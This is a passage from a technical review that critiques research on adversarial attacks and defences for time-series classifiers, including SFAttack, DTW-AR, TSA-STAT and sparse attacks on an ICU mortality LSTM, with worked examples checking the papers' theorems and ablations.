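| Phoneme | TCN | 90.1% | 85.0% | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Phoneme | InceptionTime | 89.5% | 87.1% | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Phoneme | MiniRocket | 91.7% | 91.5% | 4.6 | 6.3 |

SFAttack had the highest success rate of the seven attacks in six of the nine cases. Its perturbations were the smallest in all nine, with a reported reduction in L2 size of about 17.4%. Comparing SFAttack with the smallest competing perturbation in each case gives almost the same figure.

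Gu and colleagues set ε = 0.25 and describe it as a limit on the L2 norm, yet the perturbation sizes in the table are many times larger. The paper doesn't give their unit, so they are useful only for comparing attacks on the same dataset and classifier.

It is also unclear whether these perturbations are harder for people to see. Gu and colleagues argue that slow components are conspicuous because they shift the level of the curve, whereas fast ones look like noise. The smooth ECG attacks are based on nearly the opposite view, that sharp edges and rapid wiggles make a perturbation noticeable. A square wave has both a level shift and sharp edges, so its visibility doesn't show which view is right. Fast changes are probably easier to hide in a noisy sound recording than on the flat line between heartbeats. Unlike the ECG studies, Gu and colleagues did not test their perturbations on human viewers.

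### Is the shapelet the best place to attack?

The paper offers a theorem that, with equal L2 budgets, an attack on the shapelet always raises the loss more than an attack on the rest of the series. This is false in general. The first-order effect of an L2 budget ε on a segment is ε times the gradient's L2 norm there, so the shapelet is the better target only if that norm is larger on the shapelet than on the remaining steps. For example, if the shapelet covers the last two steps in the linear classifier with weights (0.5, −2, 1, 0.5), the weights there have a norm of 1.12, compared with 2.06 for the first two. With the same budget, attacking outside the shapelet changes the score almost twice as much.

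The proof in the appendix begins by assuming that the correct class has a higher probability after the attack on the shapelet than after the attack on the rest of the series. This assumption contradicts the theorem. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the losses are 0.51 and 0.92, so the shapelet attack has done less damage. Reversing the inequality wouldn't fix the proof, because it would then assume the conclusion.

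According to another theorem, a step along the gradient contains less of the slowest component, the constant one, than an FGSM step of the same L2 size. The proof assumes that the gradient has the same sign at every time step, and the result can fail without that assumption. For the gradient (3, −1, 1, −1), the signs add up to zero, so the FGSM step has no constant component, but the gradient step does.

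Both claims could still hold for many trained networks, but only experiments can show that.

### The random-segment comparison

If an attack succeeds within a segment chosen in advance, the classifier is sensitive to changes there, but other segments might have worked just as well. To check, one could attack many random segments of the same length with the same perturbation budget. If the attack worked better on the chosen segment than on nearly all the others, the classifier would be unusually sensitive there. Showing that it relies on the segment would still require removing or replacing the information in it.

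Gu and colleagues report one comparison of this kind and two other ablations, each removing or replacing one part of the attack. All three use InceptionTime on the ECG dataset.

| Version | Success rate | L2 size | Low-frequency size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SFAttack | 82.60% | 13.25 | 2.41 |
| Random segments instead of shapelets | 81.93% | 15.28 | 3.10 |
| No frequency filter | 82.46% | 14.67 | 5.39 |
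| Ordinary loss | 80.18% | 13.40 | 2.42 |

Random segments lowered the success rate by only 0.67 percentage points. The last row suggests that such a small difference means little. The dataset has only two classes, so the gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, and SFAttack rescales them to the same length. The two versions should therefore produce identical perturbations, yet their success rates differ by 2.42 points.

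The difference in size is larger, at 15%, and gives some support to using shapelets. But SFAttack takes a set number of steps rather than searching for the smallest perturbation that works, and the final size depends partly on whether successive steps add up or cancel out. A smaller final size therefore doesn't establish that the attack needed less change.

Each segment also covers half the series, which is too long for a clear test. A random segment of that length shares, on average, between half and three quarters of its steps with the shapelet, depending on where the shapelet lies. The two conditions are even more alike because the perturbation is only weaker outside the segment, not absent, and the filter spreads it across the segment's edges. The ablation therefore doesn't show that InceptionTime is especially sensitive to the shapelet, and it wasn't designed to test whether the model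 relies on it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, found a much clearer difference between chosen and random segments. Their attack adds up the derivatives in short windows and perturbs the intervals where the sum is large. For comparison, they kept a random part of a BIM perturbation that changed as many points as their attack did. The random version had a lower success rate on every dataset.

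The comparison still favours the chosen intervals, because BIM optimised its perturbation for the whole series and Kim and colleagues did not rerun it on the random part alone. A new attack limited to those points might have done better. Their method also picks intervals using the classifier's own gradient, so its success confirms that the gradient is a good guide to where an attack works, but doesn't test whether a pattern found in the data, such as a shapelet, influences the classifier.

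### Autocorrelation and "local" information

A perturbation can also be described by how quickly it varies, regardless of where it falls. The normalised autocorrelation compares a perturbation with a copy of itself shifted by τ steps:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t (\delta_t - \bar\delta)(\delta_{t+\tau} - \bar\delta)}{\sum_t (\delta_t - \bar\delta)^2}$$

The autocorrelation of a perturbation equals 1 at lag τ = 0. At τ = 1, it is close to 1 for a slow wave, close to 0 for random noise and close to −1 for a perturbation that alternates in sign. Moving a short perturbation from the start of a long series to the middle leaves these values unchanged, so autocorrelation doesn't identify which segment an attack targets.

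Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, use this measure to argue that small networks rely more on local than on global information. They use "local" to mean relations between nearby steps, wherever these occur in the series. However, they plot the autocorrelation of a clean series and a noisy copy, not of an adversarial perturbation.

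Their argument begins with a different experiment, an attack on InceptionTime on 128 UCR datasets. They added a penalty based on the correlation between the original series and shifted copies of the attacked one. As they moved the penalty's weight towards longer shifts, the attack's success rate gradually fell. They concluded that the network relies more on local, high-frequency information.

That conclusion is doubtful. The attacked series is x + δ, so its correlation with x has a fixed part, which comes from x alone, and a part that depends on how closely δ resembles shifted copies of x. A slow perturbation can correlate less with x than a fast one does, so the penalty doesn't separate slow perturbations from fast ones.

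Their second, more direct experiment starts from an attack called SWAP, designed to make the second most probable class the most probable, and adds a penalty on the perturbation's low frequencies. Across five networks, this raised the success rate by at most 1.4 points, but it reduced the average L2 size of successful perturbations by 30% to 44%. On three of the networks, an ordinary L2 penalty reduced the size by only 12% to 15%, with almost no loss of success. On the other two, it lowered the success rate by 18 and 21 points. High-frequency perturbations therefore seem to fool these networks with less total change, although a better-tuned L2 penalty might narrow the gap.

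### Noise and smoothing as defences

Li and colleagues also tested adding white noise to the input and smoothing it with a Gaussian filter as defences. The table gives the results for the attack with the low-frequency penalty. Each cell shows the share of attacked series that the network misclassified, followed by the average L2 size of the successful perturbations.

| Network | No defence | Noise | Smoothing |
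|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.8% / 0.74 | 66.7% / 1.02 | 69.8% / 0.62 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.9% / 0.65 | 64.5% / 1.08 | 71.7% / 0.51 |
| MACNN | 59.4% / 0.49 | 56.4% / 0.97 | 48.6% / 0.61 |
| ResNet18 | 90.8% / 0.32 | 76.3% / 0.92 | 81.0% / 0.60 |
| TS2Vec | 65.3% / 0.86 | 54.2% / 1.31 | 52.4% / 1.12 |

Both defences helped, but the attack still succeeded about half the time or more. Noise lowered the success rate more than smoothing did on three of the five networks, and less on the other two. Noise also forced the attack to make larger changes on all five, but it made InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and MACNN less accurate on clean series.

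Smoothing reduced the success rates of this attack and plain SWAP by almost the same amount. On InceptionTime, for example, the rate fell by 4.0 points for this attack and 4.3 for plain SWAP. If the networks' weakness lay mainly in high frequencies, smoothing should have hurt this attack much more, because plain SWAP has no low-frequency penalty. Attacks can evidently find slower perturbations when a filter weakens the fast ones, as the smoothed ECG attack also showed.

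Li and colleagues cite TS2Vec as evidence that networks focused on global information are more robust. But with no defence, MACNN had a lower misclassification rate than TS2Vec under four of the five attacks they tried, although the successful perturbations against TS2Vec were larger. They also did not separately measure how much global information either network uses.

### Frequency sensitivity depends on the architecture

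Perturbing frequencies one at a time is a better way to find out which ones matter to a network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain*, a study of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains a network to respond to. They added a perturbation at a single frequency to every series in a dataset, recorded the average rise in the loss, and repeated this across the spectrum.

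On RacketSports, a dataset of racket-sport movements, the two recurrent networks were more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations, while the convolutional and self-attention networks were more sensitive to middle and high frequencies. This may be because a recurrent network's state accumulates over time, so a steady shift builds up while rapid changes tend to cancel out. Huang and colleagues measured only sensitivity, so their results don't show which frequencies the networks rely on to classify.

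*FreIE* (2025) reports that most of the forecasting models it examined on one dataset showed a spectral bias, a tendency to fit low frequencies before high ones. This is another reason not to assume that networks generally favor fast patterns. The evidence is indirect, because forecasting is a different task from classification and the order in which a network learns frequencies is not the same as its sensitivity to them after training.

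The differences between architectures also limit how far the SFAttack results generalize. Gu and colleagues tested three classifiers, all built on convolutional filters, and removed the low frequencies from every perturbation. Against an LSTM, those frequencies might be the most damaging part of the attack.

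## Attacks that measure distance by time warping

The attacks described so far compare the original and attacked series step by step, so even a slight delay can count as a large change. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead compares two series after stretching time to line them up. According to *Bake off redux* (2023), a comparison of classification algorithms, nearest-neighbour classification with DTW was once the state of the art.

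### Lining up two series

DTW matches every step of a series X with one or more steps of a series Z, without ever going backwards in time. It fills in a matrix in which each cell holds the lowest cost of matching the first i steps of X with the first j steps of Z:

$$D(i,j) = \min\big(D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1)\big) + d(X_i, Z_j)$$

Here d is the cost of matching two values, for example their squared difference. The DTW distance is the number in the last cell, and the cells that lead to it form the alignment path.

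Take X = (0, 1, 0, 0) and Z = (0, 0, 1, 0), which is the same spike one step later. The squared Euclidean distance is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The cost matrix, with the best path in bold, is:

| | Z₁ = 0 | Z₂ = 0 | Z₃ = 1 | Z₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| X₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| X₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |

The path matches the first zero of X with two zeros of Z, the spike with the spike, and the last two zeros of X with the last zero of Z. The values in every matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is 0.

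With several channels, Xᵢ and Zⱼ are lists of readings, one per channel, and d is the distance between the lists, so all channels share one path. If two channels both contain the spike and only one is delayed, the shared path can't undo the delay and the DTW distance is 2. A variant that aligns each channel separately gives 0. The choice between the two versions matters if the relative timing of the channels carries information.

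### How DTW-AR works

Belkhouja and colleagues built DTW-AR, a targeted attack based on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance. It minimises the sum of the Carlini-Wagner logit loss, with a confidence margin of 5, and a term for DTW similarity.

Exact DTW is awkward to minimise. The best path can switch as the series changes, which leaves points where the distance has no derivative. Computing the matrix also takes a lot of computation. Series in the Heartbeat dataset have 405 steps, so each of up to 5,000 iterations would have to fill a 405 × 405 matrix, or 164,025 cells. Soft-DTW, a differentiable approximation, solves the first problem but still requires filling the whole matrix.

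DTW-AR avoids both problems by drawing a random alignment path P at the start and keeping it:

$$\mathrm{dist}_P(X, Z) = \sum_{(i,j) \in P} d(X_i, Z_j)$$

For Heartbeat, a path has at most 809 cells. The DTW distance is the minimum cost over all paths, so if the attack keeps the cost along the path P below a limit, the DTW distance is below that limit too.

Belkhouja and colleagues also claim that the optimisation always makes the random path the best one. They observed the best path converging on the random one on one dataset, ECG200, but the claim is false in general. For example, suppose X = (0, 1) and the path matches the first attacked value with both values of X. Using squared differences, the closest attacked series along this path is (0.5, 1), at a distance of 0.5. The diagonal path, which matches each step with itself, gives a distance of only 0.25. The attack still doesn't need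 the random path to be the best one, because it only needs the distance along that path to be an upper bound on the time-warping distance.

A more serious problem lies in the similarity term itself:

$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{dist}_P(X, X_{\text{adv}}) - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{dist}_{\text{diag}}(X, X_{\text{adv}})$$

The second part rewards Euclidean distance from the original, to push the attack towards examples that L2 attacks would miss. Both weights were 0.5 in the attack experiments. If X = (0, 1, 0, 0), the path is the bold one from the table, and d is the absolute difference, then the third attacked value z contributes 0.5|z − 1| − 0.5|z|. This equals −0.5 for every z ≥ 1, so it doesn't stop the classification loss from pushing the spike higher. With squared differences, a taller spike would even get a better score.

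The published algorithm has no step that enforces a limit on the DTW distance, and the paper doesn't report how large the perturbations were.

### A larger neighbourhood is not a safer one

Belkhouja and colleagues offer a theorem in support of DTW. For any bound δ, the set of series within a DTW distance of δ strictly contains the set within a squared Euclidean distance of δ. The containment is correct, because the squared Euclidean distance is the cost of the diagonal path, and the minimum over all paths can't exceed it. The worked example shows that the first set can be larger, since with δ = 1 it includes Z and the second doesn't. (There are trivial exceptions. If X is flat, warping it changes nothing and the two sets are identical.)

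DTW's larger neighbourhood doesn't support their conclusion that it suits time series better. A distance that is always zero would include every series in the neighbourhood, but it would be useless. The comparison depends on whether the extra candidates keep their true class.

Some series that are close under dynamic time warping (DTW) clearly belong to different classes. The series (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) have a DTW distance of 0, although one is a brief spike and the other a long plateau. Two series with the same heartbeats on a flat baseline also have a DTW distance of 0, even if the beats are regular in one and irregular in the other, as in atrial fibrillation. Belkhouja and colleagues noticed that warping paths far from the diagonal gave attacked series that no longer resembled the original, so they excluded such paths. That is sensible, but it means that a small DTW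 distance alone was not enough to preserve the class.

Their evidence that DTW keeps the class better than L2 is mostly indirect. In multidimensional scaling plots of the SyntheticControl dataset, classes cluster more tightly under DTW than under L2. They also found that L2 distances between classes can be small compared with the perturbations that L2 attacks need. On WISDM, a dataset of human activities, some series from different classes are within an L2 distance of 2, while FGSM and PGD needed ε of at least 2 to fool the network on more than 70% of the series.

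*Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) reports similar cases. On a dataset of human movements, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed several series by an L∞ distance of 1.5 or more, while many pairs of series from different classes were closer than that.

These are good reasons to distrust a norm limit on such data, but they don't show that the attacked series changed class. A perturbation can be larger than the distance to another class and still point in a different direction. With 600 values per WISDM series, most directions probably don't lead to another activity.

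No person checked the attacked series in the DTW-AR paper, and one of the paper's own tables is also hard to reconcile with the claim that closeness under DTW preserves classes. On the Epilepsy dataset, nearest-neighbour classification with DTW was right only 56% of the time, compared with 95% for a convolutional network, so the nearest series under DTW often belonged to another class. I would not read this as proof that the attack changes classes, because the result comes from a single implementation and the nearest neighbour may be much farther away than an attacked series.

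### Attack and training results

The main experiments used five multivariate datasets and a small convolutional network whose last layers are fully connected, so its output can depend on when a pattern occurs. DTW-AR reached the chosen class for every input and every target. The examples also transferred to an LSTM, which predicted the target class 65% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. After the LSTM was trained on PGD examples, the range was still 55% to 93%.

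On the wider multivariate archive, DTW-AR succeeded at most half the time against some defended networks, but FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack did no better against them. The comparison favours DTW-AR because its perturbations had no enforced size limit, and because the defended networks were trained on FGSM and PGD examples with small perturbations (ε below 1), which did not prepare them for large ones.

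For adversarial training, Belkhouja and colleagues compared DTW-AR with simple random warping, which deletes some time steps and resamples the rest to the original length. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Random warping, clean | Random warping, DTW-AR examples | DTW-AR training, clean | DTW-AR training, DTW-AR examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 40 | 42 | 29 | 42 | 82 |
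| Epilepsy | 95 | 90 | 26 | 98 | 96 |
| ERing | 94 | 90 | 43 | 96 | 99 |
| Heartbeat | 70 | 70 | 20 | 75 | 96 |
| RacketSports | 86 | 86 | 52 | 86 | 92 |

Training on DTW-AR examples never lowered clean accuracy here. This is the best evidence that most of the examples kept their original class, because training on many wrongly labelled examples would probably have lowered accuracy somewhat.

The accuracies in the last column are too high to be measures of robustness. An attacker can always leave a series unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed clean accuracy. Yet on AtrialFibrillation, accuracy under attack was 82% and clean accuracy was 42%. Belkhouja and colleagues ran their main robustness tests on examples that had fooled the original network, instead of attacking the retrained one afresh. The retrained networks may have learned to recognise traces of the attack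 that reveal the original class. Only a new attack on each retrained network would measure its robustness.

### Keeping the statistics instead of the shape

Belkhouja and Doppa's attack, TSA-STAT, constrains summary statistics instead of distance. In each channel, the attacked series must have nearly the same mean, standard deviation, root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are) as the original. The root mean square is redundant because its square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation.

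None of these statistics depends on the order of the values, so X and Z in the worked example match perfectly, as would a heartbeat and a shuffled copy of its measurements. Autocorrelation, the only order-dependent statistic among the nine candidates, did not make the final selection, which kept the statistics that the optimisation could match well. TSA-STAT rules out some changes that DTW allows. For example, stretching the spike (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) into the plateau (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) gives a DTW distance of zero but raises the mean from 0.17 to 0.67.

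The attack also replaces the added perturbation with a polynomial of the input:

$$X_{\text{adv}} = a_0 + a_1 X + a_2 X^2$$

Each coefficient of the polynomial has its own value at every channel and time step. For a single series, addition can produce any example that the polynomial can, because the difference between the attacked series and the original is itself an added perturbation. Belkhouja and Doppa's argument that the polynomial reaches examples that addition cannot is therefore wrong for a single series. The polynomial helps when one set of coefficients has to work on many series, because the change can then adapt to each input.

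In most settings on two human-activity datasets, TSA-STAT reached its target in at least 70% of cases. Its transfer rate to an LSTM ranged from 5.7% on pen trajectories to 89% on CBF. Training on its examples raised one network's clean accuracy on SyntheticControl from 90% to 97%, while training on FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner examples tended to lower clean accuracy.

The paper also offers a certificate, a guarantee that the label stays the same for any attacked series whose channel means move by no more than a computed bound. Taken literally, this can't be right, because all z-normalised series have a mean of 0 and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. The underlying theorem is about random Gaussian noise with a shifted mean, which is a much weaker threat than a chosen perturbation.

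### Defences that allow for warping

*Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) built a smooth distance related to DTW into adversarial training. The distance combines the costs of all alignment paths, with the most weight on the lowest-cost path, so it is differentiable wherever the path costs are. To save time, training uses a sample of only 15% of the paths. On some datasets, including ECG5000, the resulting networks were clearly more robust than networks trained with an L2 penalty, and on others they were about equally robust. The tests used FGSM, PGD and Gaussian noise, so they don't show whether the networks resist warping.

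The first certificate for DTW distance came in 2026, for detecting anomalies rather than for classification. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, take the median anomaly score over 1,000 noisy copies of a series. This gives a radius r within which no L2 change can alter the verdict, with high probability. They then convert r into a DTW radius e:

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \quad \text{if } r > R, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

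At each time step, the gap is the largest absolute difference between the value there and any value within the warping window. R is the L2 norm of these gaps, and M is the largest of them. For X = (0, 1, 0, 0) and a window of one step either way, the gaps are (1, 1, 1, 0), so R is about 1.73 and M is 1. An L2 radius of 1.7 therefore gives no DTW guarantee, and an L2 radius of 2 guarantees a DTW radius of 0.41. The L2 radius has to be large because it must cover every series at zero DTW distance from X.

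The share of inputs with a non-zero certificate ranged from 11% to 99.9% across datasets and detectors. The highest share belonged to a credit-card fraud detector with an F1 score of 0.003, so a detector can be certifiably stable but very inaccurate. Under a DTW-based attack on one dataset, the undefended detector's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.08, while the detector with the DTW defence scored 0.95 and the one with an L2 defence scored 0.76. The attack's budget exceeded the average certified radius, so the certificates do not guarantee these scores.

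### How a time shift appears on a perturbation map

In the worked example, Z − X = (0, −1, 1, 0). A perturbation map would show two changes in height, at the second and third steps, although only the spike's timing changed.

The same happens in longer series. If a smooth series x(t) arrives later by a small amount τ, the perturbation is approximately

$$\delta(t) = x(t - \tau) - x(t) \approx -\tau\, x'(t)$$

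Shifting a series in time changes its values most where the curve is steepest. Delaying a whole heart recording by one measurement would therefore produce a perturbation map concentrated on the steep QRS complexes, whatever the classifier. A classifier that ignores timing would give the delayed recording the same label, so a large change on the map does not necessarily mean that the classifier is sensitive to that change.

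An attack on handwriting recognition shows how misleading this can be. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026) attacked classifiers that read a character as a sequence of pen positions. Each round of their attack inserts a point halfway between two neighbours and deletes another point, which barely alters the drawn character. The attack chooses where to edit with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to score how strongly each time step supports the predicted class. The table gives accuracy in per cent on handwritten digits, with all adversarial examples made for the first network.

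| Attack | Attacked CNN | Deeper CNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| PGD | 12.4 | 74.2 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7 | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Insertions and deletions | 25.5 | 58.2 | 70.2 | 68.8 |

The edits did less damage than PGD to the network they were made for, but transferred much better to other networks. The attacked network tended to misclassify a 2 as a 4 after the edits, but as a 7 after PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

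Some characters changed class after one insertion and one deletion, and Tamura and colleagues conclude that the network had relied on a single time step to classify these characters correctly. But inserting a point after step 10 and deleting step 40, for example, shifts every point in between by one position, which changes the network's input at 30 positions. The deleted point may therefore matter no more than the others.

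The input gradient was also a poor guide to which time steps to edit. When Tamura and colleagues chose the steps by gradient size instead of by Grad-CAM, accuracy on the digits fell only to 64.6%. The gradient measures the effect of changing a value in place, not of moving it.

A DTW-AR map is also harder to interpret because the random path favours certain timing changes before the classifier's gradient has any influence. For the same series, 87% to 93% of the examples made with different paths were more than 0.1 in L2 distance from all the others. That threshold is low, so the examples may still have changed similar regions, but a map from one path isn't enough to show whether they did.

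A better display would align the attacked series with the original, then plot separately how far each step moved in time and how much its height differs from the original after alignment. For the worked example, the first plot would show the spike moving by one step and the second would show no change. On flat stretches many alignments fit equally well, so the time plot has no definite value there.

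## Intensive-care records and maps of susceptible measurements

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They used the perturbations to find the entries in a patient's record where a small error could change the prediction. Doctors and nurses could then take extra care over those entries. The perturbation map was the goal of this study, whereas in most of the work so far it was a by-product of trying to fool a classifier.

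### The records and the model

The records come from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 45,000 patients who stayed in the critical care units of a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Sun and colleagues used 37,559 records, each with 19 measurements over 48 hourly steps, or 912 cells. Six measurements are vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The other 13 are laboratory values, including sodium, creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) and lactate (which rises when tissues are short of oxygen).

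Hospitals don't run every laboratory test every hour, so many cells have no reading. Sun and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the patient's other readings for that measurement. They replaced extreme values, usually with the previous reading, and rescaled each measurement so that its lowest value across all patients became 0 and its highest 1. They added blank steps to the start of records shorter than 48 steps and cut the earliest steps from longer ones, so the last column always holds the most recent data.

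The classifier is an LSTM with 128 units, followed by a layer of 32 units and two outputs. Its AUC was 0.909, which means it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 91% of the time. Only 11% of the patients died, so even a model that ranks patients well raises many false alarms. This model flagged 81% of the patients who died, but 59% of all the patients it flagged survived.

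### A sparse attack by soft thresholding

Sun and colleagues wanted to change few cells, because small changes to many measurements could add up to the picture of a different illness. They took the logit loss of the Carlini-Wagner attack and added an L1 penalty, as in the elastic-net attack but without the L2 term:

$$\min_\delta \; \max\big(Z_y(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_1$$

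Here y is the model's current prediction, t is the opposite outcome, κ is the confidence margin as before, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of change.

To handle the L1 penalty's corner at zero, iterative soft thresholding splits each iteration in two. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the logit loss, which moves a cell's change from δ to v = δ − αg, where α is the step size and g the derivative. It then looks for the value u that stays close to v without costing too much:

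$$\min_u \; \frac{1}{2\alpha}(u - v)^2 + \lambda |u|$$

For positive u, the derivative is zero at u = v − αλ, which is a valid answer only if v is greater than αλ. For negative u, it is zero at u = v + αλ, which requires v to be less than −αλ. If v lies between these limits, the minimum is at the corner, u = 0. All three cases fit into one formula:

$$S_{\alpha\lambda}(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\,\max(|v| - \alpha\lambda,\, 0)$$

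With a threshold of 0.05, a change of 0.12 shrinks to 0.07, a change of −0.12 shrinks to −0.07, and a change of 0.03 becomes 0.

The formula printed in the paper is max(a − λ, 0). Using λ in place of αλ is harmless, because with a fixed step size it only rescales λ. But if the formula were applied to the changes from the original record, it would turn every decrease, such as −0.12, into 0, so the attack could never lower a measurement. The printed algorithm also applies the formula to the record itself instead of to the changes, which would shrink the patient's actual readings towards zero. Both are probably errors in the write-up, because the accompanying text describes shrinking deviations from the original record, and the published maps contain decreases as well as increases.

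The attack starts with no perturbation, so a cell can change in the first iteration only if its derivative is larger than λ. A blank cell on the map therefore means that its derivative stayed below a threshold, but the model's output may still depend on that cell.

### Scoring the perturbations

The attack stops as soon as the prediction flips. Sun and colleagues ran it with several values of λ and kept one result per patient, the one with the lowest distance score:

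$$D = \sqrt{M^2 + \beta P^2}$$

M is the largest change to any cell and P is the share of cells that changed. They set β to 2 because they cared more about sparsity. Suppose three values of λ give these candidates for one patient:

| Cells changed | Share of 912 | Largest change | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 27 | 3% | 0.15 | 0.156 |
| 91 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.150 |

The score selects the densest of the three. With β = 4 it would select the one with 27 changed cells, so the number of marks on a patient's map depends partly on β.

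Sun and colleagues calculated a susceptibility score for each cell across all patients by multiplying the largest change the attack made there in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed that cell at all. They then added each measurement's cell scores over the 48 hours to get a score for that measurement.

Suppose an attack changes one cell by 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.40 across four patients. The largest change times the share of patients changed gives a score of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the attack changes another cell by 0.15 for every patient, that cell's score is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15. The first cell scores higher because of a single patient, although its average change is smaller (0.105 against 0.15).

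### What the attack changed

By altering about 3% of the cells (27 of 912), the attack changed the prediction to "deceased" for more than half of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted to survive. The largest change was below 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1. Changing a prediction from deceased to alive was harder.

A change of 0.15 is modest but not negligible. The outlier rule removes values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data, so a measurement's full range is at most four interquartile ranges, and 0.15 of that range is at most 0.6 interquartile ranges. If the middle half of heart rates ran from 75 to 100 beats a minute, the change would be up to 15 beats a minute. No clinician checked the altered records. The true label is whether the patient survived, and an altered record has no outcome of its own. Calling the new prediction wrong therefore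 assumes that changes of this size would not have affected survival.

The maps show far more changes in recent hours than in earlier ones. For flipping the prediction to "deceased", carbon dioxide in the blood, albumin and glucose at the last step have the highest scores. Breathing rate, oxygen saturation and sodium are exceptions to the time pattern, with higher scores at earlier steps.

Maps for single patients also show whether raising or lowering a measurement changes the prediction. For one patient predicted to survive, lower creatinine moved the prediction towards death. This is surprising because high creatinine is the usual warning sign, though very low values can reflect muscle loss in the severely ill. The direction for sodium depended on the hour. A higher value between hours 38 and 44 moved the prediction towards "alive", while a higher value at hour 48 moved it towards "deceased".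 The network may be responding to a rise in sodium over the last few hours, which a single cell of the map cannot show.

The ranking of measurements depends heavily on which way the attack pushes:

| Measurement | Alive to deceased: rank (score) | Deceased to alive: rank (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 1 (0.64) | 2 (1.48) |
| Carbon dioxide | 2 (0.61) | 9 (0.43) |
| Glucose | 4 (0.51) | 16 (0.13) |
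| Creatinine | 5 (0.46) | 1 (1.95) |
| Lactate | 16 (0.08) | 3 (0.72) |
| Temperature | 18 (0.05) | 19 (0.04) |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 19 (0.04) | 7 (0.47) |

This could hardly happen in a linear model, because the gradient is the same for every patient and reversing the attack only reverses its sign. The LSTM's gradient depends on the input, and the two attacks start from different patients, so they measure it at different points. The lactate results in the table could arise if the model's output changed little with lactate at the low values typical of patients who are doing well, and sharply at high values. Someone who looked only at the first ranking would wrongly conclude that lactate hardly matters to this model.

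A more basic fault is that the susceptibility scores rise with the size of the change the attack needed, even though needing a larger change is a sign of robustness. The 19 scores add up to about 5.0 for the flip to "deceased" and 9.1 for the flip to "alive", the direction Sun and colleagues found harder to attack. They take high values in their map of largest changes as a sign that the classifier is certain of its predictions, yet they use the same values as a factor in the susceptibility score.

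### How gradients fade inside an LSTM

Recent readings may be more susceptible to perturbation because they predict death better than readings from two days earlier. But an LSTM's gradients can produce the same pattern even if the model makes good use of the early hours.

Because the gate f, known as the forget gate, scales the old memory at each step, a change to the memory at step t reaches the last step T after multiplication by every forget gate in between:

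$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} \approx f_{t+1} \cdot f_{t+2} \cdots f_T$$

(The approximation leaves out the indirect effect a change has by altering the gates.) If every forget gate is 0.9, the derivative for the first of 48 hours is 0.9⁴⁷, or about 0.7%, of the derivative for the last hour. If every gate is 0.99, it is 62%. How much the derivative fades depends on what the network has learned.

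The L1 penalty then sets small changes to exactly zero. Suppose the derivative at the last hour is 3λ and falls by 10% with each hour further back. Eleven hours before the last one, it is 0.94λ, below the threshold of λ. In the first iteration, the attack therefore changes only the last 11 columns and leaves the other 37 at exactly zero, although their derivatives are not zero.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed this fading and tested its effect on gradient maps. Their formula includes two more factors at each step, the output gate and the slope of the tanh function, neither of which is above 1. Memory passes from one step to the next without going through the output gate, so the formula overstates the fading. Their experiments don't depend on the formula.

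In one experiment, each series had 100 channels and 100 steps of random noise. The only difference between the two classes was a block of cells to which the researchers had added 1 or subtracted 1. When the block lay between steps 30 and 70, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the block. Yet the overlap between the gradient map and the data was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1. An LSTM with an attention mechanism, which gives every step a short route to the output, scored 0.124. (All the scores are low, partly because the measure also penalises differences in scale.)

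When the block lay in the first 30 steps, the ordinary LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Its map was blank there too, but this time the network had failed to learn from the early steps. An LSTM's map can therefore be blank at the start whether the network relies fully on the early data or not at all.

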